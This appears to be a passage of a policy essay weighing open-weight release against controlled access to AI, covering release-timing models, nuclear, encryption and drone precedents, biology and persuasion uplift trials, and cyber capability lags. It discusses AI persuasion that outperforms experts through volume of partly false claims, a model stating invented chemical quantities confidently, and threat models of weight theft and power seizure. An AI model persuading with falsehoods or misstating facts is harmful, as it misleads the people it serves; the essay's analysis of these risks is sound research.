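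Within the reference ranges, controlled access is best at 2.5 per cent of points in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse, and at 38.2 per cent in the highest quarter. Its share falls from 31.5 to 6.5 per cent as the benefits of release increase, and from 25.3 to 12.9 per cent as adversaries substitute faster. The share of points at which safeguarded open weights are best rises from 26.8 to 60.4 per cent as wide participation becomes more useful for defence.

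Defender-first release is best at 642 points in the reference ranges, but at 118 of those points its advantage is tiny, at less than 0.01.

Organisations need time to start using open weights effectively, so Commey also tested delays of up to nine months between release and effective use. With these delays, immediate safeguarded release beats defender-first release only if defenders start using the weights effectively before sophisticated adversaries do. This condition is hard to meet if large criminal groups have better hardware and fewer rules to follow than small hospitals.

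### The cost of an abusive controller

Commey's model includes a term, *I_C*, for permanent losses under controlled access, which could result from political capture, a compromised provider or the failure of a service that everyone depends on. The baseline sets this term to zero, so it leaves out the danger that a small group will use its control of AI to seize power.

In Commey's model, controlled access is best at 25.8 per cent of points when *I_C* is in the lowest quarter of its reference range of 0 to 0.65, and at 12.7 per cent when it is in the highest quarter. This cost also affects defender-first release, because the laboratory has sole control during the window. Under the model's formulas, with the other inputs at their baseline values, safeguarded open weights do better than defender-first release once *I_C* is just over 0.1. At about 0.5, controlled access does no better than minimally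 restricted weights.

The permanent loss from open weights matters just as much. Its baseline value for safeguarded weights is 0.38, or about a year and a half of the opportunistic misuse expected under that policy. Anyone who thinks one user could start a pandemic would consider this far too low. If the loss were greater than about 1.2 and *I_C* remained zero, controlled access would rank first at the baseline.

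Commey's ranges do not go above 0.9 for either of these losses. They therefore exclude much of what each side fears, since a permanent dictatorship or the death of a large part of humanity would surely be worse than a few years of ordinary misuse. To use the model, both sides must state how large and how likely they think these losses are, but these numbers cannot be derived from the model.

### Related models of release and competition

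*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) examines the timing of release more closely. In its game, a laboratory can publish a new model immediately, give it to defenders first, or withhold it from both attackers and defenders. An attacker and a defender then race to find software flaws in weekly rounds. The attacker needs to find a flaw and work out how to exploit it. The defender has to find the flaw, write, test and release a repair, and then wait about nine weeks for everyone to install it. The attacker can also study the published repair to learn how to attack systems that don't have it yet.

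Each step has some chance of success in each one-week round. If that chance is 0.25, the step takes four weeks on average. By the paper's estimates, an attacker with Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model from Anthropic, is ready to exploit a single flaw after about seven weeks, and a defender with the same model sends out a repair after about ten. But an attacker who has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, needs about twelve weeks, so on average the repair comes first.

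This is why better AI for both sides does little for the defender. When both move from the much older GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's score barely changes. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders first. The best defender-first window for that release is 24 weeks, which lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. Defender-first release remains the best choice in 80 to 95 per cent of random draws from the estimates.

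Those percentages show how stable the result is within the model, not how likely it is to hold in reality. The estimates of what each AI can do come from a panel of five imaginary security experts, all played by the language model GPT-5.1. Landolt and colleagues also had to choose a value for the cost of delay, because no public data exist for it.

The attacker in the game cannot get the new capability anywhere else during the window, so the game also leaves out the central question in Commey's model. In UK government tests that Commey cites, open models did about as well at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Some attackers could therefore have a substitute before the 168 days are over.

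*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) helps explain where such substitutes come from. In its model, AI developers compete in a race, and each cares about its position relative to its best rival. A developer that publishes its work gains from outside contributions, but its rivals can use the work too. It publishes if doing so improves its own position at least as much as the best rival's.

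Suppose a developer has a score of 50 and the leader has 100. If publishing a model adds 5 to the developer's score and 2 to the leader's, the gap shrinks by 3. Now suppose the leader has a close rival at 95. If publishing adds 3 to the leader's score and 8 to the rival's, the leader loses its whole lead. Developers that are behind therefore have more reason to publish, so a leader that withholds a model cannot expect the others to do the same.

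Mladenovic and colleagues measure social welfare by total scientific progress and do not subtract any harm from misuse. Their model can explain why a company publishes its weights, but it cannot show whether doing so is safe.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) considers what would happen if every laboratory immediately published all its findings about AI capabilities. One laboratory's research would then help all the others equally. With *N* laboratories, each would have a 1 in *N* chance of winning the race whatever it did, so none would have an incentive to rush. This argument for openness doesn't depend on arming defenders, but it requires every laboratory to take part. A laboratory that secretly withheld its best findings could use everyone else's work and pull ahead.

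## What nuclear weapons, encryption and drones show

In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union faced the problem of the secretive laboratory on a much larger scale. The United States had the only atomic bombs and was considering giving them up, but it could not be sure that the Soviet Union wouldn't secretly build its own. The attempt to control the bomb is one of the closest precedents for centralised control of AI. Strong encryption and small drones are more like spreading AI widely. The US government tried to restrict encryption before giving up, and nobody managed to restrict small drones.

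### The plan for a single atomic authority

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes a plan that consultants including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer wrote for the US State Department in March 1946. The consultants thought inspections alone would not stop countries from making bombs, so they wanted a United Nations body to own all the raw material and run every mine, refinery and plant that could contribute to a weapon. Countries could still run power stations, using fuel that supposedly nobody could turn into a bomb. The plan would have spread the use of atomic energy while centralising production of the fuel.

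The plan would have put its plants in many countries, so that no single state would end up with all of them if the authority collapsed. But treating the fuel to make it harmless, as the plan proposed, was not technically possible. Anyone who relies on the safeguards in a published AI model is similarly betting that users cannot undo them.

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a tougher version to the United Nations in June. He wanted guaranteed punishment for violators that the Soviet Union could not veto, and a survey of Soviet resources before the Americans gave up anything important. Five days later the Soviet delegate proposed the opposite order, with countries banning and destroying the bombs first and discussing enforcement afterwards. Each side wanted the other to be the first to take a step that would be hard to reverse. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International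 Control*, a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that the Soviet Union wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. The Soviet Union abstained in the final vote in December 1946 and tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan had several problems, any of which might have made it fail, and by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. They also warn that this is a single case. It is therefore weak evidence that international control of AI would fail between countries that trusted each other more. It is better evidence of how long secrecy lasts. In 1944 two senior American science officials advised that other countries could catch up within four years, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States did.

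### The forecasts of the 1960s

By 1963 Britain and France also had the bomb. In March of that year Kennedy (1963) said in *The President's News Conference* that he feared a president in the 1970s would face a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had nuclear weapons. Nine states have them today, according to *World nuclear forces*, an annual count by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. They are the four that had them in 1963 plus China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel.

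Lavoy (2004), in *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation*, traces the forecast to a secret memorandum from the defence secretary, Robert McNamara. It named eight countries that might get the bomb by 1973:

- China, India, Israel and South Africa did eventually build nuclear weapons, though not all by that date. South Africa made six and then dismantled them.
- Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never did.

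McNamara also estimated that Canada was a year or two from being able to test a bomb, but correctly rated its motivation as very low. The forecasts went wrong mainly because many countries that could have built a bomb did not want one enough. A 1985 US intelligence assessment similarly found that the incentives to build the bomb had been weaker than analysts once thought, and that the drawbacks had grown while the expected gains had shrunk.

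Sometimes analysts underestimated the danger instead. In a 1964 estimate, US intelligence analysts gave India a better than even chance of building a bomb soon, but wrongly concluded that Israel's leaders had probably not yet decided to build one (Burr, 2012, *Declassified 1964 National Intelligence Estimate Predicts India's Bomb But Not Israel's*). Kennedy's warning was also conditional. He was arguing for a nuclear test ban treaty and described what might happen "unless we are successful". The United States then worked much harder to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. A warning that leads people to act may look like a bad forecast afterwards, so Kennedy's error doesn't show that today's warnings about AI are exaggerated.

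### Treaties or scarce material

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires members without nuclear weapons to open their nuclear sites to international inspectors. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that no country has built the bomb while subject to the treaty and its inspections. North Korea left the treaty before its first test in 2006. But Iraq hid a programme from the inspectors, and may have been less than a year from a test when the 1991 Gulf War exposed it. Inspectors then began looking for undeclared sites as well as checking declared ones.

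It is hard to tell how much of the restraint the treaty caused, because countries with no interest in the bomb have the least reason not to join. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that six of thirteen statistical studies linked the treaty to less proliferation, while seven found mixed results or no significant effect. The most careful study, by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, compared members with non-members that had seemed about equally likely to join. It estimated the yearly chance that a country would pursue nuclear weapons at 1.14 per cent for members and 6.65 per cent for the others. If those rates held for ten years, the total chance would be about 11 per cent for members and 50 per cent for the others. But countries that want the bomb hide the fact, so the study may still have matched countries with very different intentions.

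The rival explanation is scarcity, since making the enriched uranium or plutonium for a bomb took an enormous industrial effort in the 1940s. Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that this barrier has since largely gone. He studied 21 national programmes to build gas centrifuges, the machines that most would-be nuclear states now use to enrich uranium. He told MIT News in a *3 Questions* interview that the technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. More than a dozen countries developed centrifuges independently, but most did not go on to build a bomb. He thinks they valued their trade and security ties more than a bomb they didn't urgently need, and that many had also come to see giving up the bomb as part of being a responsible country.

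The scarcity of fissile material probably explains much of why nuclear weapons spread slowly at first, and politics probably explains much of the restraint since. Scarcity also helps treaties work, because inspectors can only count material that exists in measurable amounts and passes through buildings they can visit, so a treaty against owning a computer file would be far harder to enforce.

The restraint also came from governments, which have territory, trade and allies to lose. There are fewer than two hundred of them, and only a few dozen could build a bomb. Kemp's explanation would not apply to a lone attacker with no trade agreements and no wish to survive. The record is therefore encouraging about states with superhuman AI, but it provides almost no evidence about the destructive individuals who worry Bostrom.

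Computing power is the closest thing AI has to fissile material. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, explains that it attracts regulators because training a leading model takes expensive data centres that are hard to hide, and their chips come from very few suppliers. He doubts that this will last, citing a projection that the cost of training a model of a given ability could fall about a thousandfold in five years. By comparison, McNamara worried that the cost of a nuclear bomb might fall by a factor of two to five. Also, someone who downloads a published model does not have to train it.

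Nuclear deterrence also works between countries with very unequal arsenals, whereas deterrence with AI might require rivals to be much more evenly matched. The United States and Russia own almost 86 per cent of the world's roughly 12,200 warheads, and China has about 620, yet neither can attack China without risking its own cities. Zaidi and Dafoe note that extra warheads add little once a country can strike back after any attack, and that there is no obvious point at which more AI capability would similarly stop adding much. If so, a few AI powers with unequal capabilities would check one another less reliably than nuclear powers do.

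### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s US officials feared that strong encryption would let spies, terrorists and drug traffickers evade wiretaps. The government treated strong encryption as a weapon under its export rules and generally allowed companies to sell only weak encryption abroad, often with keys of 40 binary digits, or bits.

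Encryption favours defence more heavily than most technologies do, because each extra bit in a key doubles the attacker's work but adds almost none to the user's. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion, which a fast enough group of computers can try one by one. In January 1997 a Berkeley graduate student found such a key in three and a half hours, using about 250 workstations. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^26 times as many possible values, and nobody could build enough hardware to try them all.

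In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip. Phones containing it would encrypt calls strongly, but two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key. Police with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could forge the data field police needed to identify a chip's key, and so keep the strong encryption without giving the government access. Few people bought the phones, partly because foreign customers had no reason to want a device that the US government could listen to, and the government gave up on the chip within a few years.

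Export controls did not keep strong encryption inside the United States. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and brought no charges. In 2000 the government dropped most of the export restrictions on commercial encryption products.

Strong encryption now protects online payments, medical records and private messages for billions of people. Criminals use it too. Ransomware gangs encrypt their victims' files and demand money for the key, and drug traffickers have bought specially secured phones. The police have partly adapted. In 2020 French and Dutch investigators broke into EncroChat, a phone network popular with organised crime, by infecting the handsets with malware, and the operation led to thousands of arrests. Some investigations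 surely failed because of encryption, and nobody knows how many, but the general loss of control that officials had feared did not happen.

The old restrictions also weakened security years later. In 2015, researchers found that many websites and browsers still supported the weak export-grade encryption of the 1990s, and that an eavesdropper could make them use it.

Wiretap systems show that intruders can exploit central access. Many countries require telephone companies to build in a way for the police to listen to calls. In Greece, unknown intruders took over these functions at Vodafone in 2004 and 2005 and tapped about a hundred phones, including the prime minister's. In 2024 US officials disclosed that hackers linked to the Chinese state had broken into several American telephone companies and copied some information connected with court-ordered surveillance. Officials then advised people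 to use encrypted messaging, which earlier officials had tried to limit.

Hosted AI creates a similar central target, because an intruder could steal the provider's records of what users ask, or the model's weights. Theft of the weights arguably combines the drawbacks of both policies, because it gives the model to a thief but not to the public. The breaches show that central access is risky, but not that it does more harm than good, since wiretaps have also helped convict many criminals.

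### Drones in Ukraine

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, cheap drones first helped the weaker army. Ukrainian soldiers and volunteers used ordinary camera drones to find Russian columns and direct artillery at them. Later they flew small racing-style drones costing a few hundred dollars into vehicles worth millions. Before the invasion, people had mostly worried that cheap drones would let terrorists attack from the air, as Islamic State had already done in Iraq by dropping grenades from commercial drones.

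Attempts to restrict supply had little effect. DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, suspended sales to Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, and China later limited exports, but both armies kept buying through intermediaries and built their own drones from imported parts. Russia copied what worked and mass-produced it. Both sides learned to jam radio signals, and then to guide drones through thin optical fibre, which cannot be jammed. Within about three years, moving in the open near the front had become dangerous for both armies. Russian operators also used small drones to attack civilians in the city of Kherson.

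Defence became more expensive than attack when Russia sent large numbers of long-range attack drones against Ukrainian cities and power stations. Each drone probably cost tens of thousands of dollars, while some of the missiles that could stop them cost a million or more. If a drone costs $50,000 and a missile $1 million, the defender pays twenty times as much as the attacker for each drone it stops. Ukraine responded with interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars, which can make defence cheaper than attack when they hit. The offence–defence balance therefore moved more than once during the war, and an estimate made in any one year would have been misleading the next.

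This is mixed evidence for dispersal. Wide access to drones helped a smaller country resist conquest by a larger one, which is what supporters of dispersal hope AI would do. But the advantage lasted only until the stronger side adopted the same tools, and after that production capacity mattered. Although drones had spread widely, they depended heavily on motors, batteries and electronics from China. Production of AI chips is similarly concentrated.

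### How closely each one resembles AI

| | Nuclear weapons | Encryption | Drones | AI models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can people copy it at no cost? | No | Yes | Designs and software only | The weights, but not the hardware |
| Does it need rare materials? | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium | No | No, though a few countries make most parts | Advanced chips for training, and for running the largest models |
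| Can anyone recall it? | Owners can dismantle it, as South Africa did | No | No | Hosted models, yes; published weights, no |
| Does it defend as well as attack? | Mainly by threatening retaliation | Mostly defends | Both, but defence was often dearer | Depends on the field |

None of the three matches AI in every respect. A published model can be copied and shared like encryption software, but encryption hides information and can't plan an attack. A model's most dangerous uses might do as much harm as a nuclear weapon without needing any fissile material. Drones, like AI, can help both attackers and defenders, but each drone has to be built, and those that explode can be used only once.

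People can also get the answer they want by choosing what to compare AI with. Naam compares it with the printing press and concludes that the danger is control, while someone who starts from nuclear weapons will see the danger in letting it spread. Even the right comparison would offer few cases to learn from. There has been no nuclear war since 1945, but we cannot tell from a single history whether that reflects good policy or good luck.

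Past technologies are useful mainly for suggesting what to check about AI. Nuclear weapons raise the question of whether inspectors can see a physical step, and how quickly that step is getting cheaper. Encryption raises the questions of whether a defender's effort forces an attacker to make a much greater one, and who else might get into a central system. With drones, the questions are how soon the stronger side will catch up and who makes the parts. For AI the answers may differ within a single model, since the same weights could help a hospital repair its software and help someone else design a pathogen. Governments could regulate bombs and encryption under separate laws, but a company that publishes a model releases all of the model's abilities at once.

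## Experiments on how much power access gives a person

People who get a powerful model may not be able to use all of its abilities. Researchers can test this by giving AI to some people and not to others, then comparing how well the two groups do. They call the difference uplift, meaning how much having AI increases a person's chance of completing a task.

Wide access is dangerous if AI greatly helps novices who want to do harm. If AI helps weak users more than strong ones, wide access makes people's capabilities more equal, and Brockman's argument for dispersal depends on them being roughly equal.

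### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial with novices, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They worked on separate tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they worked with is not known to cause disease.

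Researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet only. The AI group could use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that usually block dangerous biology questions. Everyone had access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had to work out for themselves how to do the tasks, and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

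The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed all three, a difference so small that we can conclude almost nothing from it.

AI seems to have helped more with individual steps. In the AI group, 69 per cent of people grew cells successfully, compared with 55 per cent in the internet group, and those in the AI group who succeeded did so about six days sooner. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group got through. After the trial, Hong and colleagues used a statistical model to combine the results from all five tasks, which included measuring small volumes of liquid and measuring genetic material. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task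 by about 1.4. The uncertainty range is 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have moderately reduced the chance or more than doubled it.

This result does not show that the models were safe. The researchers had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but far fewer did. The trial therefore had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. Even if AI had tripled the odds, it would have missed the effect about one time in four.

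The trial also differed from a real attack in ways that make the results hard to apply. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and did not ask anyone to join the tasks into one project. Someone who completed the tasks would still be a long way from making a weapon. But a real attacker could spend more than eight weeks on the work, and could study at home, which the trial's rules did not allow.

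The idea of uplift also improves on the earlier worked example, which counted every catastrophe that people with AI might cause. Some of those people could have succeeded without AI. Suppose *r* is the yearly chance that somebody causes a catastrophe using only the internet, and AI multiplies every attacker's chance of success by *u*. As long as the chances stay small, giving everyone AI adds about

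*r* × (*u* − 1)

to the yearly chance. If *r* were 0.1 per cent, an uplift of 1.4 would raise the total to 0.14 per cent, while an uplift of 100 would raise it to almost 10 per cent. The value of *r* here is invented, and AI might also lead more people to try. But the example shows why it matters so much whether uplift stays modest as models improve.

One of the trial's senior authors reflected on it in a post published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems. The author thinks the result should somewhat lower estimates of the risk from mid-2025 models, because most experts and skilled forecasters had expected a larger effect. However, four new leading models came out while the trial was running, so the author suggests running such trials about twice a year. A company could then tighten a model's safeguards if a trial showed they were too weak. The author notes that this works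 only for releases a company can still change, so it would not work for published weights.

### Why the novices failed

Novices do much better with AI when the whole task takes place on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The researchers also had results on four tests from experts with only the internet, and the novices with AI beat them on three.

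A common explanation for the gap between the two studies is that laboratory work depends on practical skill, which people learn by doing and watching. This is probably part of the reason, since both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

Bad advice from the AI also seems to have been part of the reason. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In the DNA task, people had to choose the right pieces from a set of 17, and the right method for joining them, before starting any practical work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group who had asked for the correct pieces, but many of them had also asked for several others and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right pieces and the right method in their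 last attempt, and 12 of them succeeded.

The 12 people who succeeded were 21 per cent of all 56 participants, but only 29 participants had chosen the right DNA pieces, so the success rate for the practical work alone could be as high as 41 per cent. The true figure may be lower, because those who chose the wrong pieces might have failed at the practical work anyway. Still, the practical work was probably less of a barrier than it first appeared, and choosing DNA pieces is the kind of problem that better AI can solve. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and handle badly written questions better.

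Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. The 2025 trial is therefore a useful baseline, but poor evidence of how much current models would help.

### Trained people and well-funded groups

The people most able to misuse AI in biology may be those who already know some biology. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) described tests of Claude Mythos 5, which the company offers only to a few trusted partners. The public version, Claude Fable 5, has the same weights but more safeguards. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

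Anthropic could not say with full confidence whether Mythos 5 would significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, so it treated the model as if it would. It judged that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind, though it said this was much less clear than for earlier models. In September 2026 Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the next version, Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

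In one of the tests, six pairs each had 16 hours to plan how to defend a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Each pair consisted of a biologist with a doctorate and a person skilled at using AI. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. Independent experts graded the plans, and two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs. The graders estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

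This suggests that AI can make up for missing specialist knowledge, but six pairs is a very small sample. Every pair had AI, so the time saved is an estimate, and nobody tried the plans in practice. The generalists were highly trained biologists, so the result is weak evidence of what someone with no scientific background could do.

In its chemistry tests, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 helped non-specialists, but people with more expertise benefited more. One reason may be that the model presented invented quantities as confidently as ones it had looked up. Users could tell the difference only by working out the answer themselves, which usually requires training in chemistry.

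Anthropic was testing its own product, and most of the evidence concerns written plans. But the company has a commercial reason to play down the danger, so its warning is more credible than a reassurance would be. If the warning is right, wide access to a model like Mythos 5 without safeguards would currently add most to the abilities of trained, well-funded groups, which are far fewer than users of AI. These groups are also the most likely to have a substitute, and Anthropic thinks a determined state would have a significant chance of obtaining the unprotected model, for example by stealing its weights.

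### Persuasion

Persuasion requires no laboratory and is as useful to a would-be ruler as to a fraudster. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people had almost 19,000 text conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted with a human or an AI that argued for the proposal, without knowing which it was, and rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

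The researchers made the contest hard for the AI. They picked the best laypeople through a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants and recruited debaters who had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, and the researchers paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

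| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

No individual debater or layperson was estimated to be more persuasive than the AI. Coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but it made no statistically significant difference to how persuasive they were.

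The AI's advantage came mainly from speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and as briefly as the debaters, it did no better than the coached debaters. The AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. The more claims a persuader made, the more opinions shifted. Whether the claims were true mattered much less, and participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

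In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with a professional canvasser raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and a conversation with the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions later faded. Among people surveyed again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a level too small to detect. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. This makes AI more useful for influencing a decision that people are about to make, such as a vote next week, than for changing a country's opinions permanently.

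If only one side has the AI, its advantage could be large. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with groups of humans. If two rival campaigns each talked to 10,000 people who opposed its position shortly before a vote, these figures suggest that the campaign with AI would win over about 4,800 and the one with human persuaders at most about 3,400. The AI could also hold many more conversations at once. Real campaigns would find it harder to get people's attention, since the participants were volunteers whom the researchers paid to chat for about 15 minutes. People who change their opinion on a policy also might not change their vote.

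Giving both sides the same AI would probably remove much of this advantage, and cheap AI could help a small charity compete with a rich one. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that cheap AI could also shift power to the companies that supply it, because these companies can decide which positions their models will argue for. That could happen even if every user had equal access. Publishing the weights would weaken this control, though a supplier could still train a bias into the model first.

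The experiments did not test LeCun's idea that personal AI assistants will block manipulation, because the participants had no AI of their own to check what they were reading. Such a check might help a great deal, since the participants did badly at spotting false claims. But whoever supplies the assistant could bias it, as in Hadshar's story of the merger.

### Who gains most

The best-known evidence that AI helps weaker workers more than stronger ones comes from customer support. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,179 support agents as their employer gradually introduced an AI assistant for answering customers. According to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of research on AI in business, the assistant helped newer and less skilled agents most and did not significantly help the most skilled or experienced. *An Automated Survey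 of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that agents with the assistant solved about 14 per cent more problems per hour on average.

The likely reason is that the AI passed on the best workers' methods to everyone else. The best workers already used those methods, so they had little to learn. This would narrow the gap in any job where good practice is easy to copy and the same problems recur.

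A gap can also narrow because the best workers do worse. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba. AI improved conversations with customers but didn't solve more of their problems, and it disrupted how the top performers worked.

The results were very different for people running their own businesses. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) studied 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya and gave a randomly chosen group an AI business adviser that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. They found no clear effect on average revenue or profit. But in a later version of the paper, they reported that entrepreneurs who had been doing badly before the experiment did nearly 10 per cent worse with the AI, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15 per cent.

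The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they differed in which advice they followed. A support agent gets a suggestion about one customer's problem and can quickly see whether it works, so using it takes little judgement. A business owner needs much more judgement, because AI might offer ten reasonable suggestions, most of them wrong for that particular shop, and the owner might not find out which for months.

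The biology results fit this explanation. Novices in the laboratory trial often failed to notice when the AI was wrong, and those who used it more did no better at growing cells. Zhang and colleagues found that the AI alone often scored higher than novices using it.

### Equal access and unequal power

Whether equal access makes people more equal depends on what the AI does for them. Suppose a less skilled person completes 10 tasks a day and a more skilled person 20. The numbers in the next table are invented, except that the fourth row uses the percentages from Kenya.

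| What the AI does | Less skilled person | More skilled person | More skilled compared with less skilled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 10 | 20 | 2 times as many |
| Adds 10 tasks a day for each person | 20 | 30 | 1.5 times as many |
| Makes each person 50 per cent faster | 15 | 30 | 2 times as many |
| Gives advice that only the skilled use well | 9 | 23 | 2.6 times as many |
| Does 100 tasks a day by itself; the less skilled person runs 50 copies and the more skilled person runs one | 5,000 | 100 | 0.02 times as many |

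Customer support resembles the second row. In the third row, both people gain and their ratio stays the same, but the skilled person's lead grows from 10 tasks to 15. Supporters of dispersal who care about prosperity could reasonably welcome this, but it would not help the weaker person restrain the stronger one.

The last row is closest to what AI agents may do. In the customer support and Kenya studies, people got advice from an AI but still had to act on it themselves. An agent acts by itself, so it removes much of a skilled user's advantage. The persuasion experiments already worked a little like this. The researchers wrote the instructions and the AI then held thousands of conversations without help, so a clumsy speaker with that system would be about as persuasive as a gifted one.

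Agents could therefore even out people's skills more than advisers could, but also widen differences in power, because people with more computing power can run more copies. Agents also still need resources such as money, laboratories, factories or an audience, and people with the same model may have very different amounts of these.

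## Measurements of how fast capability spreads and who can run it

The leading developers keep their most capable AI models closed, so people who own a copy of a model rarely own the best one. Everyone else has to wait until somebody publishes one about as good, and this wait is called the capability lag. Most 2026 measurements of this lag concern hacking, and they seem to contradict one another.

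### Counting the months between releases

To measure how far open models lag behind closed ones, researchers test an open model, find the older closed model that did about as well, and count the months between their release dates. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this for hacking in July 2026, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open models were four to seven months behind.

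The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, ranging from some a data analyst might manage to others that usually require ten years of security experience. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. The higher figure comes from simulated company networks. In one, called The Last Ones, a model has to complete a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

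AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models from January to September 2025, so the lag seems to have shrunk. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, put the lag in general capability at about four months in May 2026.

AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly overstated the lag. The lag also depends on the test. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, was five months behind on the short tasks, but in The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best closed models at hacking.

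This method measures how long open models took to reach the level of early 2026, not how long they will take to reach the level of today's closed models. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and GLM-5.2 did not match them.

### The assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A week later, a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart found it "significantly below" the best closed models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in browser software into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent. The leading US models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The US models gained full control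 of the target in 20 of the 41 tasks on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

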